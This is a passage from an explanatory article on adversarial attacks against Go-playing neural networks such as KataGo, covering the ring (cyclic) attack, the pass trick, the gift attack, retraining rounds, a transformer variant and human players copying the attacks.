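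They also asked three amateur players to check 100 examples. The amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them, and accepted the rest after longer discussion. The amateurs could confirm every losing move made by networks without search, but only 70 per cent of those made with search, because the mistakes were subtler.

The method also worked in NoGo, a game played with Go stones in which capturing is illegal. Lan and colleagues attacked a network that had won all 1,000 of its games against an older program. In 10 of 20 self-play games, they found an altered position where the network made a serious mistake that the older program could recognise.

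### Objections to the altered positions

Wang and colleagues object that the added moves create an unrealistic history. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the board position, and the altered record implies that KataGo chose to waste its previous turn. They add that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

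The objection is a good one about whether an opponent can use these positions, but a weaker one about whether KataGo understands the board. The correct move is still E1, and a person can see that from the stones without knowing which was played last. Lan and colleagues argue that a program that generalises well should play decently from any legal position, as people can.

KataGo's developers include an option in *gtp_example.cfg* to stop "bad or bogus move sequences" in the history from affecting KataGo's choices, and they recommend it for positions that KataGo did not choose to reach. The option is on by default for analysis but off for play. Rerunning the altered positions with it on would show how many mistakes remain when KataGo's choices depend only on the board.

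Wang and colleagues also point out that the successful attacks used little search. Lan and colleagues answer that some programs, such as DeepMind's MuZero, are already superhuman with 50 playouts. This is doubtful for KataGo. In an early version of their paper, Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo with 64 playouts was among the world's top 20 players, which is very strong but not superhuman. KataGo's sample settings allow 500 visits per move, ten times the largest search in the table, and Shin Jin-seo's opponent reportedly used 26,000.

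In a later version of their paper, Lan and colleagues said that the rival attack by Wang and colleagues won only because KataGo passed before capturing dead stones, which would not matter under normal human scoring. This was a fair criticism of the first attack Wang and colleagues published, but it doesn't apply to their later cyclic attack or answer their objections about history and search.

### From test positions to actual games

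Both kinds of position contain real mistakes that an opponent could punish, but neither shows that an opponent could bring them about. Dennis's board has an arrangement of stones that no sensible game would produce, and Lan's positions arise only if KataGo wastes a move first.

The features that cause these errors also occur in ordinary games, in milder forms. A large group may depend on two or three connections, each with two interchangeable points. Even if a program answered 2 per cent of threats wrongly, it would miss at least one of two threats only about 4 per cent of the time, and KataGo is probably more reliable in such familiar positions. A move can also create a danger far away without any added stones, as when a shortage of liberties becomes serious. A network that relies on recent moves may then favour moves in the wrong area.

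*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) suggests that test positions make programs look weaker than they are in normal play. It used KataGo with 1,000 visits to measure mistakes in games by professionals and by other programs. The programs made errors in 21 per cent of positions, compared with 5 per cent for the professionals, but many of the programs' errors were hopeless invasions in games that were already lost. In positions where both sides still had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning, the programs' error rate was 2.1 per cent, less than half that of the professionals. Using KataGo to measure mistakes may favour programs of similar design, although KataGo was not one of the players.

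That rate is close to the 2 per cent assumed for Dennis's board. Most errors in a normal game lose some points, which the player can often recover, but any missed answer on Dennis's board loses everything.

Lan's test for wrong evaluations has a counterpart in chess. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found that Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, a leading chess program, each sometimes gave different evaluations to positions that should be equivalent.

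Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they could find bad positions but couldn't steer a program into them, and suggested training an opponent against one particular program to do so. Wang and colleagues started from Dennis's artificial board, but the opponents they later trained had to reach a winning position from an empty board by legal moves.

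## The cyclic attack: a program that does not see its own stones are in danger

In 2022 and 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, only to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. Even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat any human, the adversary won 97 per cent of the games. It won by capturing a huge ring of stones that KataGo could easily have saved, but KataGo left local threats unanswered. People have since learned to bring about the same mistake without a computer's help.

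### Training against a fixed opponent

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained a second program, the adversary, on games against it. They call this victim-play, in contrast to self-play, where a program's opponent improves along with it. In a game, the adversary could only place stones and pass, like any other player, but during its search it could run KataGo's network on any position. It had no access to the network's parameters, so anyone who can run a copy of a program could attack that program in the same way.

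The adversary's network started with random parameters. It trained only on its own turns, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The adversary lost almost every game at first, but KataGo's extra training targets, such as ownership prediction, helped it learn from the losses. Its network had 6 blocks, compared with 40 in the victim's, and needed about a fiftieth as much computation per evaluation.

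The most important change was to the search. The adversary searched its own moves in the usual way, but on KataGo's turns it picked a reply at random according to KataGo's policy. With enough playouts, the value of a move $a$ therefore approaches

$$V(a) = \sum_b p_v(b)\, V(a,b)$$

where $p_v(b)$ is the probability that KataGo's policy gives to reply $b$, and $V(a,b)$ is the adversary's value after that reply.

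Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attacking move is worth −0.9 against the one correct reply and +0.9 against anything else. An ordinary search that finds the correct reply rates the move close to −0.9. But if KataGo's policy gives that reply a probability of only 2 per cent, the adversary's search rates the move at 0.02 × (−0.9) + 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The adversary takes these probabilities from the network it is playing against, so it has evidence that its opponent will miss the reply. AlphaGo's pointless threats against Lee Sedol also depended on him missing an obvious answer, but AlphaGo had no evidence that he would.

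This method treats KataGo as if it played without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's own search on each of KataGo's turns in the tree, but they used it in only a few tests because it multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

The adversary started against weak opponents so that it had a chance of winning early on. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history. In the run that produced the cyclic attack, the adversary first played an early 6-block network and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network without search, that network got 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. At these stages the adversary had to win 75 per cent of its games before moving on.

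### The passing trick

The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. The games used a version of Tromp's rules that removes only stones trapped inside the opponent's pass-alive groups before scoring.

The adversary secured one corner and left a few weak stones on the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured them, but it passed too early, and the game ended when the adversary also passed. The weak stones touched KataGo's empty areas, so KataGo got no points for those areas and lost.

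This attack worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. In all 250 sampled games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99.5 per cent after its last move, but KataGo won only three.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted that the pass attack showed a real weakness, since two people would have agreed that the weak stones were dead. But KataGo had trained on these rules, and its options for human-style play were off, so it did lose by the rules it was using. A stronger objection is that a little search prevents the mistake. According to the project's page *Pass attack*, the trick works only up to around 8 visits per move.

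Wang and colleagues fixed the problem with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But in some seki positions, a player who may not pass eventually has to give up their stones, and another adversary learned to set up such positions. In one example, the rule turned an 8.5-point win for KataGo into a 25.5-point loss.

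### How the attack developed

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, studied games from different stages of the training. Early wins came from captures with no clear pattern. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary's method was to let KataGo build a large group with few liberties and surround it with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo would then fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect some stones, and the adversary would capture the whole group.

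This attack beat KataGo consistently when KataGo played without search, but almost never when it used 4,096 visits. KataGo could usually save the group until just before the capture, so searching only a few moves ahead was enough to find the danger in time.

A very early KataGo network resisted the attack better than the strongest one. When far ahead, it often captured stones in atari and made other simple defensive moves that seemed unnecessary, and some of these happened to save the large group. Pelrine compared this to human beginners, who defend too much because they can't tell when a defence is necessary. Stronger networks play elsewhere more often, which is normally better but leaves them open to this attack.

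The adversary mostly attacked rings from about 270 million training steps onward. It struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to make the capture unavoidable several moves in advance.

### One game from start to finish

*Game analysis* includes Pelrine's notes on a typical game, in which KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opens badly, and by move 9 KataGo's estimated chance of winning is over 90 per cent. A strong human player would also have a large advantage in this position.

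At move 20, the adversary starts building a small group in the upper left. The group's only room for eyes is a two-by-two square, too small for two eyes, so most players would call the group dead. Elsewhere, the adversary plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and lets KataGo take the centre. Pelrine suspected this helps later, because KataGo is then so strong in the centre that it ignores moves there.

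KataGo surrounds the small group with a ring of its own stones. This is normally a good way to kill a group, but the small group is dead only if the ring is safe, and the ring doesn't have two eyes. From move 74, the adversary uses its "dead" stones to help surround the ring from the outside. This takes more than a hundred moves, and the ring ends up in a capturing race with white stones on both sides of it.

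Many of these moves are local threats. Some close a gap through which the ring could have connected to other black stones, and others fill one of the ring's liberties. When KataGo wins, it saves the ring by connecting it or by capturing some of the stones around it. When it loses, it plays elsewhere. As the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* observes, it often chooses the small, slack moves that programs make when they are far ahead.

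If the ring were safe, even a one-point move elsewhere would be better than defending it. But losing a 40-stone ring changes the score by at least 80 points. KataGo compares the two moves correctly but uses the wrong value for the ring.

KataGo can still save the ring until the adversary plays move 189. Pelrine thought that someone who had played for only a few months might find one of the saving moves. The game lasts another 109 moves after move 189, and KataGo loses by 83.5 points.

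In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until very late, often until one move before the capture. In one game with 4,096 visits per move, the estimate swung back and forth during a ko fight. It was 91 per cent at move 248, below 1 per cent at move 250, and above 99 per cent at move 254. It fell below 1 per cent again at move 266, returned to 99 per cent at move 268, and collapsed for the last time at move 272, one move before the capture. The search probably found the capture at some of these moves and missed it when a few extra exchanges delayed it. The adversary's estimate changed much more gradually.

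### How much search KataGo would need

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches, which were against KataGo without the passing repair:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour even on powerful consumer hardware. That many visits is nearly 400 times the search reported for KataGo's match against Shin Jin-seo. With only 50 games, the attacker's true win rate could plausibly be between about 58 and 84 per cent, but KataGo would still lose most games even at the low end of that range.

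Training the adversary would have taken a single V100 graphics processor about 2,223 days, or six years, but Wang and colleagues used many processors at once. That is about 14 per cent of the computation used to train the victim. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent, already won 94 per cent of its games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits. Much of the computation went into running KataGo's search in the later stages, so the adversary needed less than 2 per cent as many training games as KataGo.

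Pelrine tested whether KataGo could find the right defence with more search, using ten positions from games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to save the game. Its top choice was a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

Some mistakes took a lot of search to correct even though the capture was close. In six positions, KataGo played the losing move only three moves before the capture. With 500,000 visits, it solved five of these. In the sixth, it still chose the wrong move after a million visits but found the right one after 2.5 million. The policy had likely given the key move a very low probability.

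Training against more search also led the adversary to settle the outcome earlier. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in games against KataGo with less search. Wang and colleagues revisited five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. They gave it a billion visits at its last chance in each game, and it chose a losing move every time.

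### A weak player that beats KataGo

The adversary plays Go like a beginner, so its wins over KataGo reveal a particular weakness in KataGo rather than greater skill. According to *Human games*, Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice player, beat the adversary by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. The adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

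The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search modelled its human opponents as if they would reply like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubted that a better model would have changed much, because the attack did not work well even against some other KataGo networks.

The adversary also makes bad mistakes against KataGo. Pelrine looked at ten of its losses, and in all of them KataGo had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the stones. Its search sometimes predicted that KataGo would not defend, so the capture did not seem urgent. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, often with moves that would have made sense anyway for finishing a game it was winning.

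*Transfer* describes tests of the adversary against two other programs, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent) by capturing rings. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang pointed out that a 3.5 per cent win rate against the world's top-ranked player would imply a place in the top 250. The adversary loses to novices, so its few wins show that these programs share the weakness.

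Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may judge rings no better than KataGo does, despite the low win rates against them. David Wu had tested both programs and MiniGo, another program of this type, on positions with rings, and all three misjudged them badly. Wu suggested that these programs may happen to prefer moves that make the ring harder to set up. The adversary was also predicting KataGo's replies, so it would often have been wrong about what these programs would play next.

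### People learn the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used the attack himself, with no computer help while playing. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the server. In the remaining game, he captured the ring but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. With nine stones, a top professional would beat any opponent almost every time.

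Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. In the game against KataGo, he had set up the inner group by move 36. By move 95, he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was to complete the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. The attack can therefore work even when completing the ring is KataGo's best move, because KataGo fails to defend the ring later.

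According to the blog post, the attacker makes a small group in the program's territory, waits for the program to surround it with a ring of stones, and then loosely surrounds the ring. The attacker's outer stones don't need eyes as long as they stop the ring from escaping. The attacker then starts filling the ring's liberties, even if counting suggests that the race is lost, because the program will often play elsewhere. Pelrine added that the attacker needs enough points on the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

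Other players have repeated the attack. Wang and colleagues list human wins against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, another open-source program. Tony Wang also mentioned a Chinese player who appeared to have beaten versions of KataGo that started with nine handicap stones. The attack doesn't always require Pelrine's skill, since a 5-kyu player (roughly an average club player) reported using it successfully on another Go server.

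The cyclic attack therefore meets all the conditions for an exploitable mistake. KataGo loses a game it was winning, and opponents can cause the mistake repeatedly and punish it by capturing the ring. But the attack isn't ordinary play, because a player who didn't know about the weakness would have little reason to build a dead group and then start a capturing race that looks lost.

### Counting around a ring

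According to Wu, the network counts a ring's liberties or eyes more than once. Each layer of the network reaches only nearby points, so a simple way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties along the way. Wu compared this to a game of telephone, with separate messages travelling in each direction.

This can be written out for a simple line of stones, where each liberty belongs to only one stone. If stone $i$ has $\ell_i$ liberties, its count after $T$ steps is

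$$C_i = \ell_i + \sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(\ell_{i-k} + \ell_{i+k}\right)$$

A line of stones has two ends with nothing to add beyond them, so each liberty counts once. In a ring of 24 stones, a message returns to its starting point after 24 steps and keeps going. If the ring has 6 liberties, then after 72 steps the messages have gone round three times in each direction, and the count is at least 36. A 40-block network has room for about 80 steps. The real network surely does something more complicated, but this example shows how a rule that works for a line can greatly overestimate the safety of a ring.

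The same mistake with eyes would be even worse. If the network counted a ring's only eye twice, it would treat the group as having two eyes and therefore as safe, whatever surrounded it. KataGo's input gives the exact number of liberties for groups with three or fewer, but by the time a ring has so few, it may be impossible to save.

Counting correctly around a ring requires keeping track of which stones and liberties have already been counted. That is harder to learn, and ordinary self-play rarely requires it. Wu estimated that fewer than one in a thousand games contain a large ring that is not already safe for some other reason. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are much more common, and the network can recognise them within a few layers.

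In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu added that the faulty rule may give the right answer even when a large ring appears. In an ordinary group, an eye may be false, meaning the opponent can eventually force the owner to fill it to save part of the group. But if the stones also connect the long way round a ring, the owner may not have to fill the eye. Two eyes that look false can then keep the ring alive, a shape known as a two-headed dragon. Programs were already known to misjudge this shape, but until the adversary's games nobody knew that an opponent could produce such rings consistently.

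### Evidence from broken rings

The best evidence for Wu's explanation comes from breaking a ring without changing much else. Wu edited many positions and watched how KataGo's prediction of who would own each point changed. The large error appeared when he added a connection that closed a ring, but not when the same stones surrounded a group without linking back to each other. Other changes that did not affect the result of the capturing race also did not produce the error.

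Wang and colleagues did a similar test with pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, which closed or broke the ring. These stones didn't affect the groups' liberties or the best next move, and they changed the score by at most a point. But many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

The researchers also compared the network's internal activations for a closed ring and a broken one. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels changed in a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. As a check, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels no longer stood out.

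This suggests where the misjudgment shows up in the network, but not how it happens. Unlike Du, who studied how Leela Zero judges ladders, Wang and colleagues didn't overwrite the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation changed. The differences between the original and retrained networks also became large from about layer 21, so layer 26 may only reflect an earlier error. The results don't show that the channels count liberties or eyes.

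When RobertJasiek asked in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* how anyone could know what the network had learned, Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" But he described evidence from smaller networks he had trained years earlier. In a long group, those networks predicted that stones near an eye would survive, but not stones too far away for the information to reach them. This supports the idea that the network passes information along a group step by step, though it doesn't show that the network counts twice around a ring. Wu was over 70 per cent confident in the general explanation.

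*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questions whether double counting is the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, since those groups don't form large rings, and KataGo makes the same error with rings whose liberties are mostly on the outside.

The explanation is harder to apply to the game that Pelrine annotated, in which KataGo misjudged a ring with one stone missing. Pelrine thought the network probably still treats such a shape as a ring. This is plausible if the ring's owner can easily fill the gap, but it means the error can't depend only on whether the stones already form a closed loop.

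The role of convolution is also uncertain. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports the same weakness in a program built on a transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. Convolution therefore cannot be the sole cause. Wu's point about training could still be right, since a transformer trained on few large rings may also learn a rule that fails on them.

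## Attacks on retrained and redesigned programs

If KataGo misjudges rings because it has trained on too few of them, the obvious repair is to train it on more. David Wu began doing this in December 2022, and the adversary that had won 97 per cent of its games soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the repaired network, and it won again. Retrained adversaries have beaten every other repair that researchers have tested against them, including one that replaced the convolutional network with a transformer.

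### More rings in KataGo's training

Wu wrote positions by hand, based on the adversary's games, and had KataGo start 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from them. By his estimate, fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary games contain a large ring whose safety is in doubt, so this would have increased the number of such games by at least 80 per cent. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged.

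By May 2023, KataGo without any search beat the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But that adversary was fixed, and a real attacker can keep training. When Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network, it won 47 per cent of its games, even though KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had received about 3.3 times as much training on rings. After more training, the adversary won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary's shapes had varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary had to specialise because KataGo's extra training left fewer ways to attack it.

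In February 2024 Wu also added positions from this adversary's games, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had attacked the May 2023 network and trained it further against the May 2024 network. It learned to build a longer and larger ring, and won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. The additional training would have taken one V100 graphics processor 293 days, compared with about 41,500 days for the KataGo network it beat.

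The larger-ring attack also worked against older networks. It beat the December 2023 network in 35 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, more often than the adversary trained against that network did. KataGo had therefore been open to this attack all along, but nobody had found it yet, so Wu could not have added positions from it.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page of the research project's website, describes a game in which the adversary outlines its inner group from move 41 and begins to surround the future ring around move 129. It also connects some of its own stones, giving the groups outside the ring plenty of liberties. KataGo then has to respond to the danger earlier to save the ring by capturing one of those groups. KataGo closes the ring itself at move 198, when the ring can no longer be saved. The adversary captures it at move 233 and wins by 120.5 points.

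A person in KataGo's place could usually prevent this by capturing the group inside the ring first, since that group has few liberties and no way to gain more. Tseng and colleagues use this idea to define a successful repair. They call a program human-robust if even an observer who knew everything about the game could not find a moment to hand the decision to an ordinary player who would consistently get a much better result. The player must find the better move on purpose, so a beginner who saves the ring only by defending too much does not count. None of the repaired programs met the standard, because amateurs could stop the attacks almost every time.

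In the interview that Go Magic published, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. The result of a capturing race can depend on how many liberties the groups share, how large their eyes are, whether there is a ko and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Six such features with four versions each would combine in 4,096 ways, and each combination could occur in rings of many shapes. Even if hand-written examples cover the common cases, an adversary needs to find only one case that they miss.

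### The gift attack

KataGo can also lose a won game without forming a ring. Tseng and colleagues found this when they took an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to attack rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned to make KataGo give up two stones for no gain, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

In its simplest form, the trick needs three points in a row, A, B and C, at the edge of a group belonging to the adversary. The group is dead because it has only one eye. KataGo has a stone on B, while A and C are empty, and KataGo's other stones surround C on its remaining sides. KataGo could connect its stone to them by playing at C, and the group would stay dead. What happens instead is this:

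1. KataGo plays at A. Its stones on A and B now have one liberty left, at C.
2. The adversary plays at C and captures both stones. The stone it has just played also has only one liberty, at B.
3. KataGo would like to capture that stone by playing at B. But this would leave a KataGo stone on B and nothing on A or C, which is the position from before the gift. The superko rule forbids the move, so KataGo has to play elsewhere.
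4. The adversary plays at B. Point A is now a second eye, and the dead group has come back to life.

One variant of superko forbids repeating a board position only when the same player would be to move. Under this variant, KataGo could recapture, because it was KataGo's turn before the gift and would be the adversary's turn after the recapture.

Offering the stones is pointless under either rule. If KataGo could recapture, the three moves would restore the old position with the adversary to move, so KataGo would gain no more than by passing.

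The first game on the project's page shows the whole process. By move 24, KataGo, playing White, has an estimated 98 per cent chance of winning. The adversary later invades KataGo's territory, notably at moves 117 and 127, with stones that should eventually die. KataGo first offers two stones at move 206. This does no harm yet, and KataGo repeats the offer several times there and on the left side. But at move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top, so one more eye would save its group. KataGo offers two stones again at move 344, and the adversary captures them at move 345. KataGo cannot recapture, and the adversary makes the second eye at move 347. KataGo still seems to be ahead until it makes the same mistake on the left at move 366. It loses by 10.5 points.

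KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network input marks the moves that superko forbids. But the recapture becomes illegal only after the adversary has taken the two stones, so the input does not yet mark it when KataGo offers them. When Wu changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from positions in which the rule makes no difference.

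The search does apply the rule correctly, but at 512 visits it can still miss the danger, even though the adversary's group comes to life only three moves after the gift. Tseng and colleagues think the attack works only when KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but does not search the following moves closely. If there are much more valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those. If there are none, the search predicts that the adversary will continue in the same area and is more likely to find the danger. Both conditions are harder to meet together as the search grows, and the attack's success drops sharply above 1,024 visits.

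A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, suggested that the attack pushes the collapse too far ahead for the network to detect. That would explain the network's wrong evaluation, but the collapse is only three moves away, which is not far for a search. More likely, the search gives too few playouts to the adversary's best continuation, as it does with other replies that the policy gives a low probability.

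The weakness may have existed before the attack. This adversary won no games against the original 2022 victim, even when that network used only 4 visits. But Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions the adversary set up, so it had probably just learned to steer one particular network into them. After Wu added such positions to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

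### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could make each repair only after somebody had found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up by training the two sides in turn. They started with the original adversary and the 2022 KataGo network it had beaten. In each round they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. During its training, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go.

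KataGo learned each defence quickly. With 256 visits, it soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against each round's adversary, though rarely all of them, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 days of V100 GPU time, while training the adversaries took 5,114 days, about 18 times as long. The main obstacle was therefore finding new attacks for KataGo to learn from.

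After the ninth round of defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary again. It won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. It also won 36 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never played in training.

Every adversary in the series attacked a ring, but the details changed. In the second round, the group inside the ring was very large. In the fourth to sixth rounds, the adversary first claimed an area and let KataGo invade, which cut off the group that would end up inside the ring. Later versions put one or more kos inside the ring, and the last one used a small diamond of stones. To a person these are all the same attack, and anyone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop the others, but KataGo had to learn to stop them more or less one at a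 time.

The training also made KataGo slightly worse at normal Go. At 4,096 visits it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from, which won 66 per cent of the games between them. It was still far stronger than any human.

The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did badly against the KataGo versions they had trained against, but the final adversary beat those versions too. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck improving a poor attack.

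### Attackers that skipped the nine rounds

An outside attacker would see only the finished program, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries directly against it. One began from the same early version as the gift attacker and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. It leaves many of its stones in atari and gets KataGo to build a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two points between them, the owner takes the other, just as on Dennis's board. In one game on the page *Iterated adversarial training*, KataGo makes its first joint at move 24 and has a large ring by move 102.

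Once the ring is short of liberties, the adversary threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects, which is normally the right answer, but this uses up one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo should have captured one of the many stones in atari instead. This is the opposite of its mistake on Dennis's board, where it lost because it failed to answer a threat of this kind.

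The other new adversary passes on its first few moves and later builds a more ordinary ring. When it plays Black, KataGo could answer its first pass by passing too and win at once because of komi, but a setting in these games prevented that. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

The table gives the results of Tseng and colleagues and the earlier result for the May 2023 network. The last column gives the total compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim.

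| Victim | Attack | Games won by the adversary | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a nearly fixed inner shape | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
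| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with bamboo joints | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring after opening passes | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |

A program wins half its games against a copy of itself, so an attacker who uses as much training as the victim's developers did can always reach a 50 per cent win rate. The larger ring attack won more than half its games with 9 per cent as much training as the victim, which was using far more search than it needs to beat any human.

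The repairs made attacks harder. The original adversary won 72 per cent of games against the unrepaired KataGo at 10 million visits, and none of the later ones come close to that. The gift attack and the two direct attacks on the nine-round program also fail against a large search. These three adversaries did not need to search more than the victim to win. They used 600 visits to its 512, but with only 64 visits they still won between 55 and 91 per cent of their games, and without search they won 13 to 29 per cent.

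The nine-round program may still be vulnerable to outsiders at high search, despite the 4 and 5 per cent results. The final adversary of the series shows that attacks on this program can work at high visit counts. Progress had slowed in both training runs by the end, but the original adversary also improved little for several hundred days of processor time before it suddenly found an attack that worked at high visit counts.

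### A transformer trained from scratch

All the programs known to lose to ring attacks appeared to use convolutional networks, and Wu had linked their double counting around rings to this design. Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution was the cause by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a transformer developed for images. They trained it only on self-play games, without any of the ring positions Wu had written.

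The new program learned more slowly than a convolutional one and was weaker for the same amount of computation. With 32,768 visits its estimated rating was 3,863, just below the highest rating a human had ever reached. With 65,536 visits the estimate rose to 3,974.

Tseng and colleagues also paid two professionals to play the transformer. It beat Yilun Yang, then lost to Ryan Li, who chose the Flying Dagger opening. KataGo's training includes positions from this opening that the transformer had not trained on. According to *Vision transformer*, the project's page on the experiment, the transformer made several mistakes in the sequence, and Li kept his advantage to the end. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a second game and lost by 4 points. His win came from ordinary play, and the opening is easy to repeat. This single game suggests that a strong program without special training on the opening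 may have a weakness that professionals can use.

The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The retraining used a lot of compute, taking 409 V100 days compared with 563 for training the transformer itself. But the aim was to test whether a transformer would avoid the mistake, and this one still made it.

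In one of these games the transformer played what is usually the right defence. It closed a ring around the adversary's central group at move 248 and captured the group at move 255. The adversary then played back into the empty space and built a new inner group. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position by hand on an 11×11 board. Black was winning, but the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent over ten trials at 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure dropped to 1.7 per cent, which was about right. At 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

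The adversary also beat the transformer on 13×13 boards, much as the original adversary could beat KataGo on boards as small as 12×12. This is evidence against the objection that the transformer's 16 layers may be too few to work out whether a large ring is safe, because it should then have done much better on small boards. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error.

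A small convolutional program was trained in a similar way for comparison. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this program, so its attack did not depend on anything peculiar to transformers. Both programs became easier to beat with the original ring attack as they grew stronger. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which may mean transformers are slightly more resistant.

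*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports a more encouraging result for ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers took 24 positions with rings from the original adversary's games and had the adversary play 30 games from each. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network 70.4 per cent of the time and ResTNet 23.9 per cent. ResTNet also predicted which stones would survive more accurately than the convolutional network did.

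ResTNet's design probably helps it evaluate rings. But it played the original adversary, which had never trained against it. KataGo's May 2023 network did even better against that adversary, but lost almost half its games after the adversary retrained. Both networks in the ResTNet comparison were also trained on a million human games instead of self-play, so the result may not carry over to a program like KataGo.

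### Which of the attacks people can use

Kellin Pelrine, who had already beaten KataGo with the original ring attack, studied the new adversaries' games and tried to copy their play without a computer's help. The transformer was the easiest target, and he beat it at 65,536 visits by building a square inner group and giving the stones outside the ring many liberties.

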